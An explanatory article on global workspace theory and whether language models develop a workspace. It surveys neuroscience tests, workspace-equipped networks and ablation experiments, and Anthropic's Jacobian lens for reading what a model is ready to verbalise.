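# Do trained neural networks develop a global workspace?

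## The workspace theory and the networks it is applied to

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how a brain made of many separate processes can act on shared information. In his account, specialists do most of the brain's work. Each specialist is a process that does one kind of job, such as recognising faces or parsing sentences, largely on its own. A small shared channel, the global workspace, connects them. Contents compete to enter the workspace, which admits only a few at a time, and whatever enters becomes available to all the specialists at once.

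Nobody designed today's large language models to contain such a channel, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that training had produced something like one in Anthropic's Claude models. They named this small set of internal representations the J-space. How closely it resembles a global workspace depends on what the theory requires and how these networks are built.

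### Specialists and a shared channel

According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Baars drew partly on AI research into cognitive architectures and described the workspace as a kind of blackboard. In the blackboard systems of early AI, independent programs worked on a problem by reading from and writing to a common store. Baars also compared the workspace to a theatre, where a large audience of specialists sits in the dark and all of them see whatever is on a small lit stage.

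The theory is meant to explain results like those of a well-known experiment in which people watch a film of a basketball game and count the passes. Many of them fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. On the workspace account, the viewer's visual specialists start processing the gorilla, but the counting occupies the workspace, so the information never reaches the specialists for speech, memory and planning, and the viewer can't report it afterwards. Someone who watches without counting sees the gorilla easily and can name it, point at it, or suspect the experimenters of a trick. The workspace makes the content available to every process that might use it, so gorilla detection needs no dedicated connection to each one.

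The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory's best-known biological version with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that conscious access evolved to connect specialists that would otherwise work in isolation, so that they can share their expertise and combine in new ways for new tasks. A routine task can run on fixed links between the few specialists it needs, but a new task has no such links. In their review *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige likewise describe the theory's reason for broadcast as flexibility, rather than settling conflicts between rival actions. Circuits in the basal ganglia can settle those conflicts without conscious access, by releasing one action and suppressing its competitors, so competition alone is not a sign of a workspace.

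The evolutionary claim is partly about history, which is hard to check, and partly about usefulness, which is easier to check because training, like evolution, keeps whatever improves performance. If a shared channel is a good way to do flexible work, training might arrive at it too. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the workspace may be a universal solution on which biological and artificial systems converge.

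### The neuronal version and ignition

Baars described the workspace in abstract terms. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache proposed that its physical basis is a network of pyramidal neurons with long axons, spread through the brain but densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. These neurons amplify a selected representation, keep it active and pass it across the cortex. Some of the areas that receive it produce speech, which is why researchers have often used verbal report to test whether a representation entered the workspace.

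The neuronal version also predicts that contents enter the workspace in an abrupt, all-or-none way, called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache write that a stimulus that crosses the threshold of awareness sets off a sudden, self-amplifying change about 250 milliseconds after it appears. Activity spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other regions, persists there, and strengthens the circuits that first extracted the information. A stimulus below the threshold produces a wave of activity in the relevant specialists that dies away.

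When experimenters repeatedly present a stimulus exactly at the threshold, they find two clusters of responses, one strong and one weak. This suggests that the stimulus either enters the workspace or doesn't on each trial, since gradual entry would produce a spread of middling responses. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige count this kind of nonlinearity as the theory's strongest evidence. They cite the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. People tend either to see the second target or to miss it, with little in between.

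The neuronal version also predicts that the workspace has limited capacity. Attending to one thing can keep a person from noticing another, as in the gorilla experiment, or merely delay their processing of it. When two tasks come close together, the first can delay the second by hundreds of milliseconds.

### Four conditions

Testing a machine for a workspace requires a definition that does not mention neurons. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) went through several scientific theories of consciousness and extracted from each a set of "indicator properties", stated in computational terms, that one could look for in an AI system. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), adapted the entries for workspace theory into four conditions:

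1. The system has multiple specialists, each capable of sophisticated work, running in parallel.
2. The specialists connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so that information has to pass through a bottleneck and some mechanism must select what gets through.
3. The contents of the workspace go to all the specialists.
4. What enters next depends on what is in the workspace now.

A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds it has a bottleneck but no broadcast, because only one decoder receives the code. A public noticeboard broadcasts, but it may have room for every notice and therefore no bottleneck. The fourth condition, that the current contents influence what comes next, makes the workspace useful for thinking because it can then use one specialist after another to carry a task through several steps.

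Butlin, Shiller and colleagues also separate three claims that tend to be confused under the word "workspace". The weakest is that a system has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, while it cannot do so with most of its others. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms for entering it and for influencing the rest of the system. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure the theory describes, including specialists and broadcast. Evidence for a privileged set is not by itself evidence for the other two claims. The same commentators add that the full structure is contested, and probably idealised, even for the human brain.

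### How the theory stands for brains

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest direct test so far, comparing the neuronal workspace theory with integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi, and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as passing, and neutral teams did the experiments. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people, who looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors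 outside the head and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

The workspace theory's prediction about timing fared worst. Its supporters had predicted a burst of ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since the viewer's experience changes both times. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. Poor sensitivity probably doesn't explain this, because the same analysis found the pattern in visual areas.

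The results on conscious content were also a problem for the theory. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, with about 70% accuracy in the electrode data, compared with more than 95% from the back of the brain. They could not tell which face or object it was, or reliably tell which way a face was pointing, though the viewers plainly saw this. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some conscious contents, perhaps abstract categories and not fine detail.

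The recordings also did not show sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, the central prediction of integrated information theory. The measure of communication between regions that had been agreed in advance supported neither theory. A second, exploratory measure found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that process faces and objects, as the workspace theory predicts. The consortium declined to declare either theory the winner.

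The result matters less for artificial networks than it might seem. Ferrante and colleagues stress that they tested where and when each theory's mechanism should appear in the brain, and that the computational core of either theory is hard to test directly. A language model has no prefrontal cortex, so predictions about that region do not apply to it. The missing second burst is more relevant because it concerns how a workspace updates its contents, not only where it is located. Its absence makes ignition a less reliable test, because lacking ignition would not distinguish a network from the brain as clearly as the theory implies. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further round of tests in monkeys and mice.

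### Access and experience

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious". A mental state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for the control of action and for report. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee. One of Block's worries was that experimenters, who relied on what people could report, might find the brain's machinery for access and mistake it for the machinery of experience. People might have experiences that they forget too quickly to describe.

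Researchers disagree about whether access and experience are in fact separable. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information is simply having it enter the workspace. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that others read workspace theory as a theory of access alone, which leaves open why broadcast should come with any experience. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige object to the strong form of Block's division because, they argue, no measurement could establish a kind of consciousness separate from access.

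Experiments on language models measure which information is available to which computations, so they bear directly only on access consciousness. Whether a network with a workspace would experience anything is a separate question, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it.

### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the network keeps a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, known as the residual stream. At the start, this vector encodes little more than which token is there. It then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds its output to the vector.

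A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time, passing its vector through a large bank of artificial neurons to compute something new from it. Both add their output to the stream rather than replacing what is there. If *h* is the vector at some position as it enters a layer, the heads together add *a*, giving *h* + *a*. The MLP block takes that sum as its input and adds *m*, so the next layer receives *h* + *a* + *m*. Anything an early layer adds therefore stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it.

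After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Each run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A good continuation of the text "The currency of the country whose capital is Oslo is the" is "krone", but the text doesn't mention Norway. A network could produce this answer by copying information about Oslo to the final position, working out "Norway" in a middle layer, and using that in a later layer to find the currency. The intermediate result, "Norway", would exist only as a pattern in the residual stream. Much of the evidence about workspaces in language models concerns intermediate results of this kind.

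During training, the network makes this prediction repeatedly over an enormous body of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the resulting base model further to behave as an assistant. Nobody specifies at any stage which components should specialise in what, or sets aside part of the stream for shared contents.

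### Where a workspace could be

The parts of the theory have possible counterparts in this machinery, some more natural than others.

| Part of the theory | In the brain | Possible counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Circuits for vision, language, movement | Attention heads, MLP blocks, or circuits made of several of them |
| Limited channel | Long-axon neurons, densest in frontal, parietal and temporal cortex | A small set of representations within the residual stream |
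| Broadcast | Long-range connections across the cortex | Later layers reading the stream; attention heads copying contents to later positions |
| Selection that depends on current contents | Competition for entry, biased by attention | Earlier layers shaping what later layers compute |
| Ignition | A sudden, sustained change about 250 ms after a stimulus | A sharp switch from one layer to the next |
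| Feedback | Recurrent loops that keep a content active | Successive layers standing in for successive moments; output tokens returning as input |

Every component reads from the residual stream and adds to it, which makes the whole stream a candidate for the workspace. But the stream also carries routine information, such as the length in characters of a line of text, and researchers disagree about whether a shared store with so much capacity can count as a workspace. They have therefore looked for a limited channel in smaller sets of contents inside the stream.

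The first and last rows fit less easily. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors like those the theory assigns to the brain, and a forward pass has no recurrent loops. Information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, so a result from layer 40 cannot return to layer 10 within the same pass. It can reach the lower layers only through a token that the model outputs and then reads as input.

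## What a network gains from a shared channel, and tests with networks built to have one

Every component of a transformer can read the whole residual stream, but it can use an earlier result only if that result is in a form its weights pick out. In the Oslo example, suppose one attention head writes "Norway" along one direction in the stream and another head writes it along a different direction. A later MLP block that supplies currencies then has to detect both directions. If every component that identifies a country uses the same direction for "Norway", the block has to detect only one, and so does any other block that supplies the country's language or neighbours.

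### Writing a result once

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model might develop a workspace because a common format lets the network write an intermediate result once and have many processes read it. This could help a model that has to chain steps of reasoning and apply the same general operations in many contexts.

Counting translators gives an idea of the gain from a common format. Suppose *n* specialists each keep their results in a private format, and each needs the results of all the others. Every ordered pair then needs its own translator, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1). With a common format, each specialist needs one translator to write into it and one to read from it, for a total of 2*n*. Eight specialists would need 56 translators with private formats and 16 with a common one. A ninth would add 16 translators with private formats but only 2 with a common one. The common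 format reduces the number of translators only when there are more than three specialists. Three need six translators either way, and two need four with a common format but only two with private ones.

Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, built such an arrangement for whole language models. They left the weights of small Gemma-2 models unchanged and trained two adapters for each model. One translates the model's key-value cache, the stored internal state that its attention heads look back at, into a shared space, and the other translates from that space into the model's own format. Each adapter was about a quarter of the size of its model, so connecting eight equal models in pairs would take adapters with a total size of 14 models, compared with 4 using the shared space. The method worked for models that specialised in different languages,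 started from different random weights or differed in size. A model with 100 million parameters continued a text better when it received the translated cache of a 400-million-parameter model than when it worked alone. The experiments show that networks can learn a common format, but they provide little evidence about how much adapter size it saves, because the pools held only two or three models, too few for the saving to appear.

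In a single network trained as a whole, a shared format saves on training examples rather than on separate translators. Without one, training has to build each link between a writer and a reader from examples in which that pairing mattered, and some pairings hardly occur in text. With a shared format, a block that has learned to use "Norway" from one source can use it from any other, even in a combination that never came up in training. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, similarly argue that specialists that learn to communicate only in pairs may coordinate badly in new situations.

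On this argument, we should expect a network to use both private links and a shared channel. A private link can carry information in whatever form suits the one component that receives it, so for a frequent routine it may work as well as a shared format, or better. The results that benefit from sharing are those with many possible uses.

The number of translators does not depend on how much the channel can hold. Eight specialists need 16 translators whether the channel carries one result at a time or a thousand. Definitions of the workspace often combine a common format with a limited capacity. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), for example, describes it as a common representational space of fixed capacity. But Dery and colleagues wanted their shared space to carry more than text can, and it has a common format without being small. VanRullen and Kanai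 (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, expected a shared space to need at least about as many dimensions as each specialist's own space, but far fewer than all of them together. Their reason for the upper limit was that a bottleneck forces the system to select what is relevant, which is unrelated to translation. A small capacity needs a separate argument of this kind, based on selection, interference between contents or the computation needed to process them.

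### What brains pay for and training does not

Long connections in a brain take up space, use energy and delay signals, so evolution would have favoured keeping most connections short. This leaves groups of neurons doing much of their specialised work in isolation, and the workspace is supposed to connect them. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain's physical constraints probably also favoured a dedicated type of cell for making these connections, the long-axon neurons of their theory. They note that computers have different constraints.

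In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson simulated the evolution of small networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. Networks selected only for performance did not become modular. When selection also penalised connections, the networks split into modules and adapted faster to new tasks.

Later work found that penalizing connections also produces modules in networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark, in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), gave each artificial neuron a position in space and added a penalty for long connections to the loss. On small tasks, the networks separated into visible modules. Jascha Achterberg and colleagues (2023) obtained modules in a similar way in recurrent networks,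 which feed their own activity back into themselves. These experiments concern the separation of specialists, which comes first in the theory's account of why a workspace is useful, but none of them looked for a workspace itself.

The standard loss for a language model measures only how badly the model predicted the next token, with no penalty for connections between components. Setting a connection's weight to zero normally saves no computation either. Many developers add weight decay, which penalises large weights regardless of which components they connect or how far apart those components are. A transformer also has no separate wires between components in different layers, so training cannot save any by removing them. These components communicate through the residual stream, which is built into the architecture from the start. A private link is a direction in that stream that one component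 writes to and only one later component reads.

So both brains and artificial networks are under pressure to develop a common format, but the pressure to develop isolated specialists acts mainly on brains. If training produces anything like a workspace, we should expect a shared format more than sharply separated specialists around it. Dehaene and Naccache's explanation of the J-space fits this, since they attribute its appearance in training to its usefulness for flexible planning.

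### Early designs

Researchers have also built networks with a workspace to see whether it helps. VanRullen and Kanai proposed connecting separately trained networks, such as ones for vision, language and movement, through a "global latent workspace". A latent space is the internal code a network uses to represent its inputs. In their design, the current task produces a query, each network produces a key, and the networks whose keys match the query connect to the workspace. The workspace then translates the selected content into the codes of all the other networks. If the system saw a tiger, it would immediately have the word "tiger" and a plan to flee, but it would speak or run only if the network for speech or movement was connected.

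Matched examples for every pair of networks would be hard to find, since no particular smell goes with a position in a video game. VanRullen and Kanai therefore suggested training on round trips, in which the system translates content from one code to another and back, and training reduces the difference between the original and the result. Benjamin Devillers and colleagues later built a version with two networks, one for vision and one for language. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that the round trips let the system learn from unpaired data and reduced the number of matched image-text examples it needed. A shared channel doesn't reduce the number of translators when there are only two networks, so the benefit here was in data.

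Goyal and colleagues put a workspace inside a single network. Ordinary attention compares every position with every other. They replaced these comparisons with a few shared memory slots, and treated each position as a specialist. At each layer, the network goes through three steps:

1. The current contents of each slot produce a query, and the state of each specialist produces a key and a value.
2. The match between a slot's query and the keys gives each specialist a weight, and the slot takes in the weighted mixture of their values. In a stricter version, only the few best-matching specialists may write.
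3. Every specialist reads from the slots by the same kind of matching and adds the result to its own state.

With 100 specialists and 5 slots, pairwise attention takes 10,000 comparisons, while the workspace takes 500 to write and 500 to read. The design also meets Butlin and colleagues' fourth condition, because the slots' current contents help determine what enters next.

Performance gains were uneven. One task was to find the final position of a target object in a video of moving objects, some of which cover others. A transformer with pairwise attention got 70.8% right, and the two versions with a workspace got 71.1% and 71.3%. These gains are about the size of the uncertainty in the baseline. On 36 pairs of Atari games, adding a workspace to a network of ten recurrent modules raised the median score by 13% on one game of the pair and 11% on the other.

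Goyal and colleagues ran another test that bears more directly on capacity. They varied the number of slots in a network that had to predict how bouncing balls would move, and measured how well it distinguished the balls internally, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
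| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

A workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace, and with ten slots most of the benefit was gone. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for a limited channel. The result does give some support, but it comes from a single task with a handful of objects, and the best number of slots may depend on how many objects there are to track.

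A limit on capacity also doesn't have to create competition. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* describes an agent with up to four slots, which experimenters can switch off. A new item goes into the first empty slot. If all the slots are full, it replaces the item in a fixed slot, regardless of how important either item is.

### Chaining operations

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) tested whether a workspace helps a network carry out several steps in a row. The network had to add two numbers and give the last digit of the sum. It had three specialists: one took in a digit, one increased a digit by one, and one gave the answer. To add 3 to 2, the network should read the 2 into the workspace, use the second specialist three times, and send the resulting 5 to the third.

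A small recurrent network called the router controls the sequence. At each step it produces three gates, *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃, which are positive and add up to 1. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are what the input, incrementer and output specialists offer the workspace, its new state is

*w* = *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + *g*₃*x*₃.

The gates also control what the incrementer and the output receive from the workspace's previous state. In the first version, the researchers designed the three specialists by hand and trained only the router. It learned the correct sequences and got every sum right. In the second version, the digits were handwritten images, and the researchers trained the incrementer and the translations into and out of the workspace. Accuracy was 90%.

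For comparison, the researchers trained two models without a workspace, a transformer and an LSTM (a standard recurrent network), on the same sums. They left out some of the values to be added, retrained all three models, and tested them on the missing values. The workspace model did significantly better in every condition except one, in which the models trained on adding the values 1 to 7 and had to add 8. It also took longer to become confident when it had more to add, as expected if it were counting. The other two models' states hardly changed over time, which suggests that those models had memorised answers.

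However, the comparison favours the workspace model, because the researchers used the version with hand-designed specialists. It started with a perfect incrementer and only had to learn how often to use it, while the other two models had to learn addition from examples. The experiment shows that a workspace and the right specialists together generalise well, but not how much of this comes from the workspace. The router also sees only the number to be added, not the workspace's contents, so the sequence of steps doesn't depend on them, although the theory requires it to. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest adding this dependence in later versions.

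### Adding a workspace to pretrained models

Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues (2026) added a Global Key-Value Workspace to large language models that were already trained. According to Huang and Wang, it selects components from the model's key-value cache, writes them to a shared workspace, and sends the result back to all the components. They report that the modified models reasoned better than the unmodified ones, and that selecting fewer components kept much of the performance of full broadcast with less computation, but they don't give the size of these effects.

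If the summary is right, a tighter limit on what entered this workspace reduced the computation needed but did not improve accuracy. In the bouncing-ball test, by contrast, a larger workspace did worse. The summarized results also suggest that an added broadcast can improve a pretrained transformer, although the extra processing might account for part of the gain.

In *MANAR*, Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026) change the attention layer by inserting a central workspace built from a trainable memory of abstract concepts. They argue that standard attention lacks a bottleneck because it lets every position communicate with every other.

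### The Access-First Global Workspace

A network's workspace might carry information that other specialists go on to use, or it might merely be a convenient place to put a finished answer, and a better score isn't enough to tell which. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model, the Access-First Global Workspace, in which they could distinguish the two. It has 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module can read only records of who holds what, such as "The holder of football is Jeff", and another only records of where people are, such as "Jeff is in the room". The other two have no records. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both kinds of record, and the two modules that read them are connected only through the workspace.

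The model runs four rounds for each token of its answer. In each round, the two readers look something up in their records, and all four modules write a packet. The model mixes the packets according to learned weights and sends the mixture to every module, where it influences the next look-up. The module responsible for the question, here the location reader, gives the answer from its own final state and last look-up. The workspace has no direct path to the output. Training corrects only the final answer, so the model has to learn what to send without direct feedback on the packets.

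He and Wu trained four such models, which together answered 98% of new two-step questions correctly. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions, and by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one reader. This drop shows dependence on the workspace, not an advantage over an ordinary transformer. The design makes some of the drop inevitable, but the models had come to depend on the workspace more than the design required. With it off, they answered only 21% to 27% of the two-step questions correctly, while the best possible guesses from the answering module's own records would have been right about half the time.

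In the main test, He and Wu replace one packet in the original run with the packet that the first reader wrote for a second input. In the original input, the records place Jeff, who holds the football, in the room and Bill in the hospital. In the second input, Bill holds the football and the records place him in the kitchen. If the location reader does not use the packet, the answer stays "room". If the packet already contains a finished answer and the location reader only forwards it, the answer becomes "kitchen". If the packet carries the information that Bill has the football and the location reader then looks Bill up in its own records, the answer becomes "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs.

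The models gave this third answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. Further interventions traced the effect to the look-up. Restoring the location reader's original look-up, with the foreign packet still in place, brought back the original output in 2,047 cases. Changing only the look-up and keeping the original packet reproduced the foreign packet's effect, also in 2,047 cases. The packet worked like an address that directed the location reader to Bill's record.

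He and Wu also tested broadcast to several receivers. They trained two models in which three modules held people's locations, colours and access rights and all read the same workspace. Replacing a single packet made all three modules give the predicted new answer in 84% of 1,024 cases, compared with 3% without the replacement. This is close to what the reuse argument describes, because the source writes one result and the three modules use it for different purposes.

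Competition mattered little. When He and Wu fixed the mixing weights so that every module always contributed equally, the models still answered 2,001 of 2,048 two-step questions and combined the broadcast with their own records.

### When the network has another route

In the main models, information can get from one reader to the other only through the workspace. He and Wu also trained models with alternatives to this route. In one design, a single module could read all the records, and the output stage could read the workspace directly. This model had four modules, four rounds, a competitive workspace and a broadcast to every module, so it nominally had most of the features the theory requires. It learned to answer questions about short stories in which people move around and pick things up. Two models of this kind answered all 8,192 test questions, half of which needed two steps.

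They did so without using the broadcast. Setting it to zero, or replacing it in all four rounds with the broadcast from a different question, changed none of the 2,048 outputs. The one module with access to the records did both look-ups itself, one after the other, and kept the intermediate result in its own state. Training had instead turned the workspace, which was meant for communication, into a place to store output. The output stage read part of the answer from it, and erasing it there made 405 of the 2,048 answers wrong.

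Other variants show that a network doesn't always take the alternative route.

| Alternative route | What the trained models did |
|---|---|
| None (the main models) | Combined the broadcast with the answering module's own records in 97% of cases |
| The answering module can read both sets of records and could work alone | Still combined them in 97% of cases |
| The sending module can read both sets and could send a finished answer | Still combined them in 97% of cases |
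| As above, with the answering module's records scrambled during training | Sent a finished answer, which the other module forwarded in 511 of 512 cases |
| One module reads everything, and the output stage reads the workspace | Left the broadcast unused |
| A direct link between the readers, initially set to zero | Left the link unused and kept using the workspace |
| A direct link, with the workspace switched off for half of the training examples | Used both |

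To test whether the models in the second and third rows kept to the workspace because their training began with one-step questions, He and Wu trained eight more from scratch with two-step questions included from the start. These models combined the information too. But scrambling the answering module's records in a quarter of the two-step training examples was enough to make four models send finished answers in most cases. Small differences in the training data can therefore determine which module combines the information.

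He and Wu do not establish why the single reader bypassed the broadcast when a module with access to both sets of records did not. The two designs differed in several ways, including the task. A plausible reason is that the single reader's neighbours had no records, so it had nothing to learn from them. When a second module did hold useful information, the network kept using the workspace during training even though it could have done without it.

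### Many open routes

Information can take many routes between the components of a pretrained transformer, through the residual stream and the many attention heads. If one component uses another's output, training may send that output along a direction that only those two use, a direction shared with other components, or both. The component may also recompute the information. Given the bypass result, finding representations with the structure expected of a workspace, even ones that many components can read, does not establish that the network uses them as a workspace.

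Researchers often test a candidate workspace by removing it and measuring the damage, but this can mislead in a network like this. The models in the last row of the table answered 364 and 363 of 512 questions correctly. Setting the workspace to zero reduced those scores by only 22 and 6, so it looked almost unnecessary. But their training had included a workspace set to zero. When He and Wu instead filled it with contents from another input, the scores fell by 96 and 84. Doing the same to the direct link reduced them by 124 and 59, and disrupting both routes reduced them by 255 and 239. In both models, the combined loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses, because each route could partly make up for the loss of the other.

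A large effect can also mislead. The models that only forwarded a finished answer failed without the workspace, just like those that combined information. An ordinary replacement test didn't distinguish them either, because the two inputs usually differ in a single fact, and forwarding and combining then lead to the same answer. He and Wu ran this single-fact version on one model of each kind, and both switched to the new answer in all 512 cases.

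The same problem would arise in the Oslo example. Suppose an experimenter replaces the pattern for "Norway" with one taken from a text about Tokyo, and the model answers "yen". A later component may have looked up Japan's currency, or the pattern may already have contained "yen". The experimenter could distinguish these cases by using invented currencies. Suppose the first text states that Norway pays in shells and Japan in beads, while the text about Tokyo states that Japan pays in feathers. After the replacement, the answer "shells" would mean that the model did not use the new pattern. "Feathers" would mean that the pattern already contained the answer, and "beads" would mean that the model took the country from the pattern and looked up its currency in the first text.

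He and Wu ran a test of this type on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained transformer. The model first answered a question about who owned something by writing a name. It then saw a list of names and locker codes and had to give the owner's code. When He and Wu replaced the internal representation of the name, the number of answers giving the new name's code from the original list rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. Of the 72 outputs that changed, 70 passed both look-up tests, which here changed where the attention heads were reading. When they blocked attention to the name altogether, the model still gave 69 correct answers, compared with 100 normally, so it had other ways to find the owner.

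The replacement left almost half of the answers uncombined, far more than in the purpose-built models, as expected when information can take several paths. The test also had an advantage over experiments on hidden reasoning, because the model had written the name out and He and Wu knew exactly where to intervene. In experiments on hidden reasoning, researchers first have to find the intermediate result, such as "Norway", which appears nowhere in the text.

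## How the Jacobian lens finds what a model is ready to say

In work published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic borrowed the test of verbal report from experiments on people. They searched Claude models for representations that a model could put into words if asked, then tested whether those representations did the other things expected of a workspace, such as carrying hidden intermediate results like "Norway".

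Most of what a model could talk about has little effect on its next word. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) gives the example of a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" and immediately retrieves "basketball", although that word is unlikely to come next and may only be needed sentences later. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation.

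Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, therefore takes later words into account. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose one number in the residual stream vector *h* at layer *l* and position *t* changes by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final-layer vector at that position, as well as those at later positions, because attention heads carry it forward. For any one of these final vectors, dividing the change in each of its numbers by the original change gives one column of a matrix called the Jacobian. Repeating this for every number in *h* gives the other columns. Multiplying the Jacobian by any small change to *h* gives approximately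 the resulting change in that final vector.

The matrix depends on the text, because the network is not linear and the same small change can have different effects in different places. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

The average covers all starting positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. This gives one matrix per layer, which the researchers compute once and can reuse on any text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used in most of their experiments, they stopped the calculation one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

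To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix and then applies the model's own final steps:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the vector, *W*ᵤ is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by score gives a list of words.

Each row of the product *W*ᵤ*J*ₗ is the J-lens vector for one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) expresses a token's score as the inner product of its vector with *h*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A token therefore ranks high when *h* has a large component in the direction of the token's vector.

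Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 while it followed an instruction to count to five and introspect deeply. The model output only the count. But in the middle layers the lens listed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which tracked the count's progress and appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the lens listed the next output token instead.

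### Why the lens averages over contexts

In a single text, a direction's effect on the output depends on how the model is using it. Suppose a direction represents Norway, and we add a little of it in three different contexts. The invented figures below show how much this raises the scores of three words.

| Context | "krone" | "Oslo" | "Norway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text asks for a currency | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
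| The text asks for a capital | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The text asks for a country | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

We would conclude from the first context alone that the direction means "krone". But the direction affects "krone" and "Oslo" for only one kind of question each, while it affects "Norway" in all three contexts, so "Norway" has the highest average. Dehaene and Naccache call the averaging the "conceptual heart" of the method, because it separates representations that are ready for report from those that happen to affect the output in one context.

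Averaging does not remove the associated words, so a word on the list may only be related to the concept the model is using. Most of the 1,000 passages are also unrelated to any given concept. For a passage about cooking, for example, the calculation measures what adding a trace of "Norway" would do.

Averaging over only ten passages was enough for the lens to find hidden intermediate results better than two older methods, and more passages brought modest gains. Needing so little text makes the lens practical for outsiders to use. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, computed one for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages.

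### Two older lenses

The older of these methods is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies *W*ᵤ directly to an intermediate activation. As *U-Space* (2026) explains, this treats all the later layers as if they changed nothing. The approximation is reasonable near the end of the network but gets worse in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same concept along a different direction. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a separate map for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction.

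One test prompt required the model to identify the planet Mars and then give its colour. In successive layers, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens produced meaningless fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the network's depth, before showing "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, so its top reading missed the intermediate step, "Mars".

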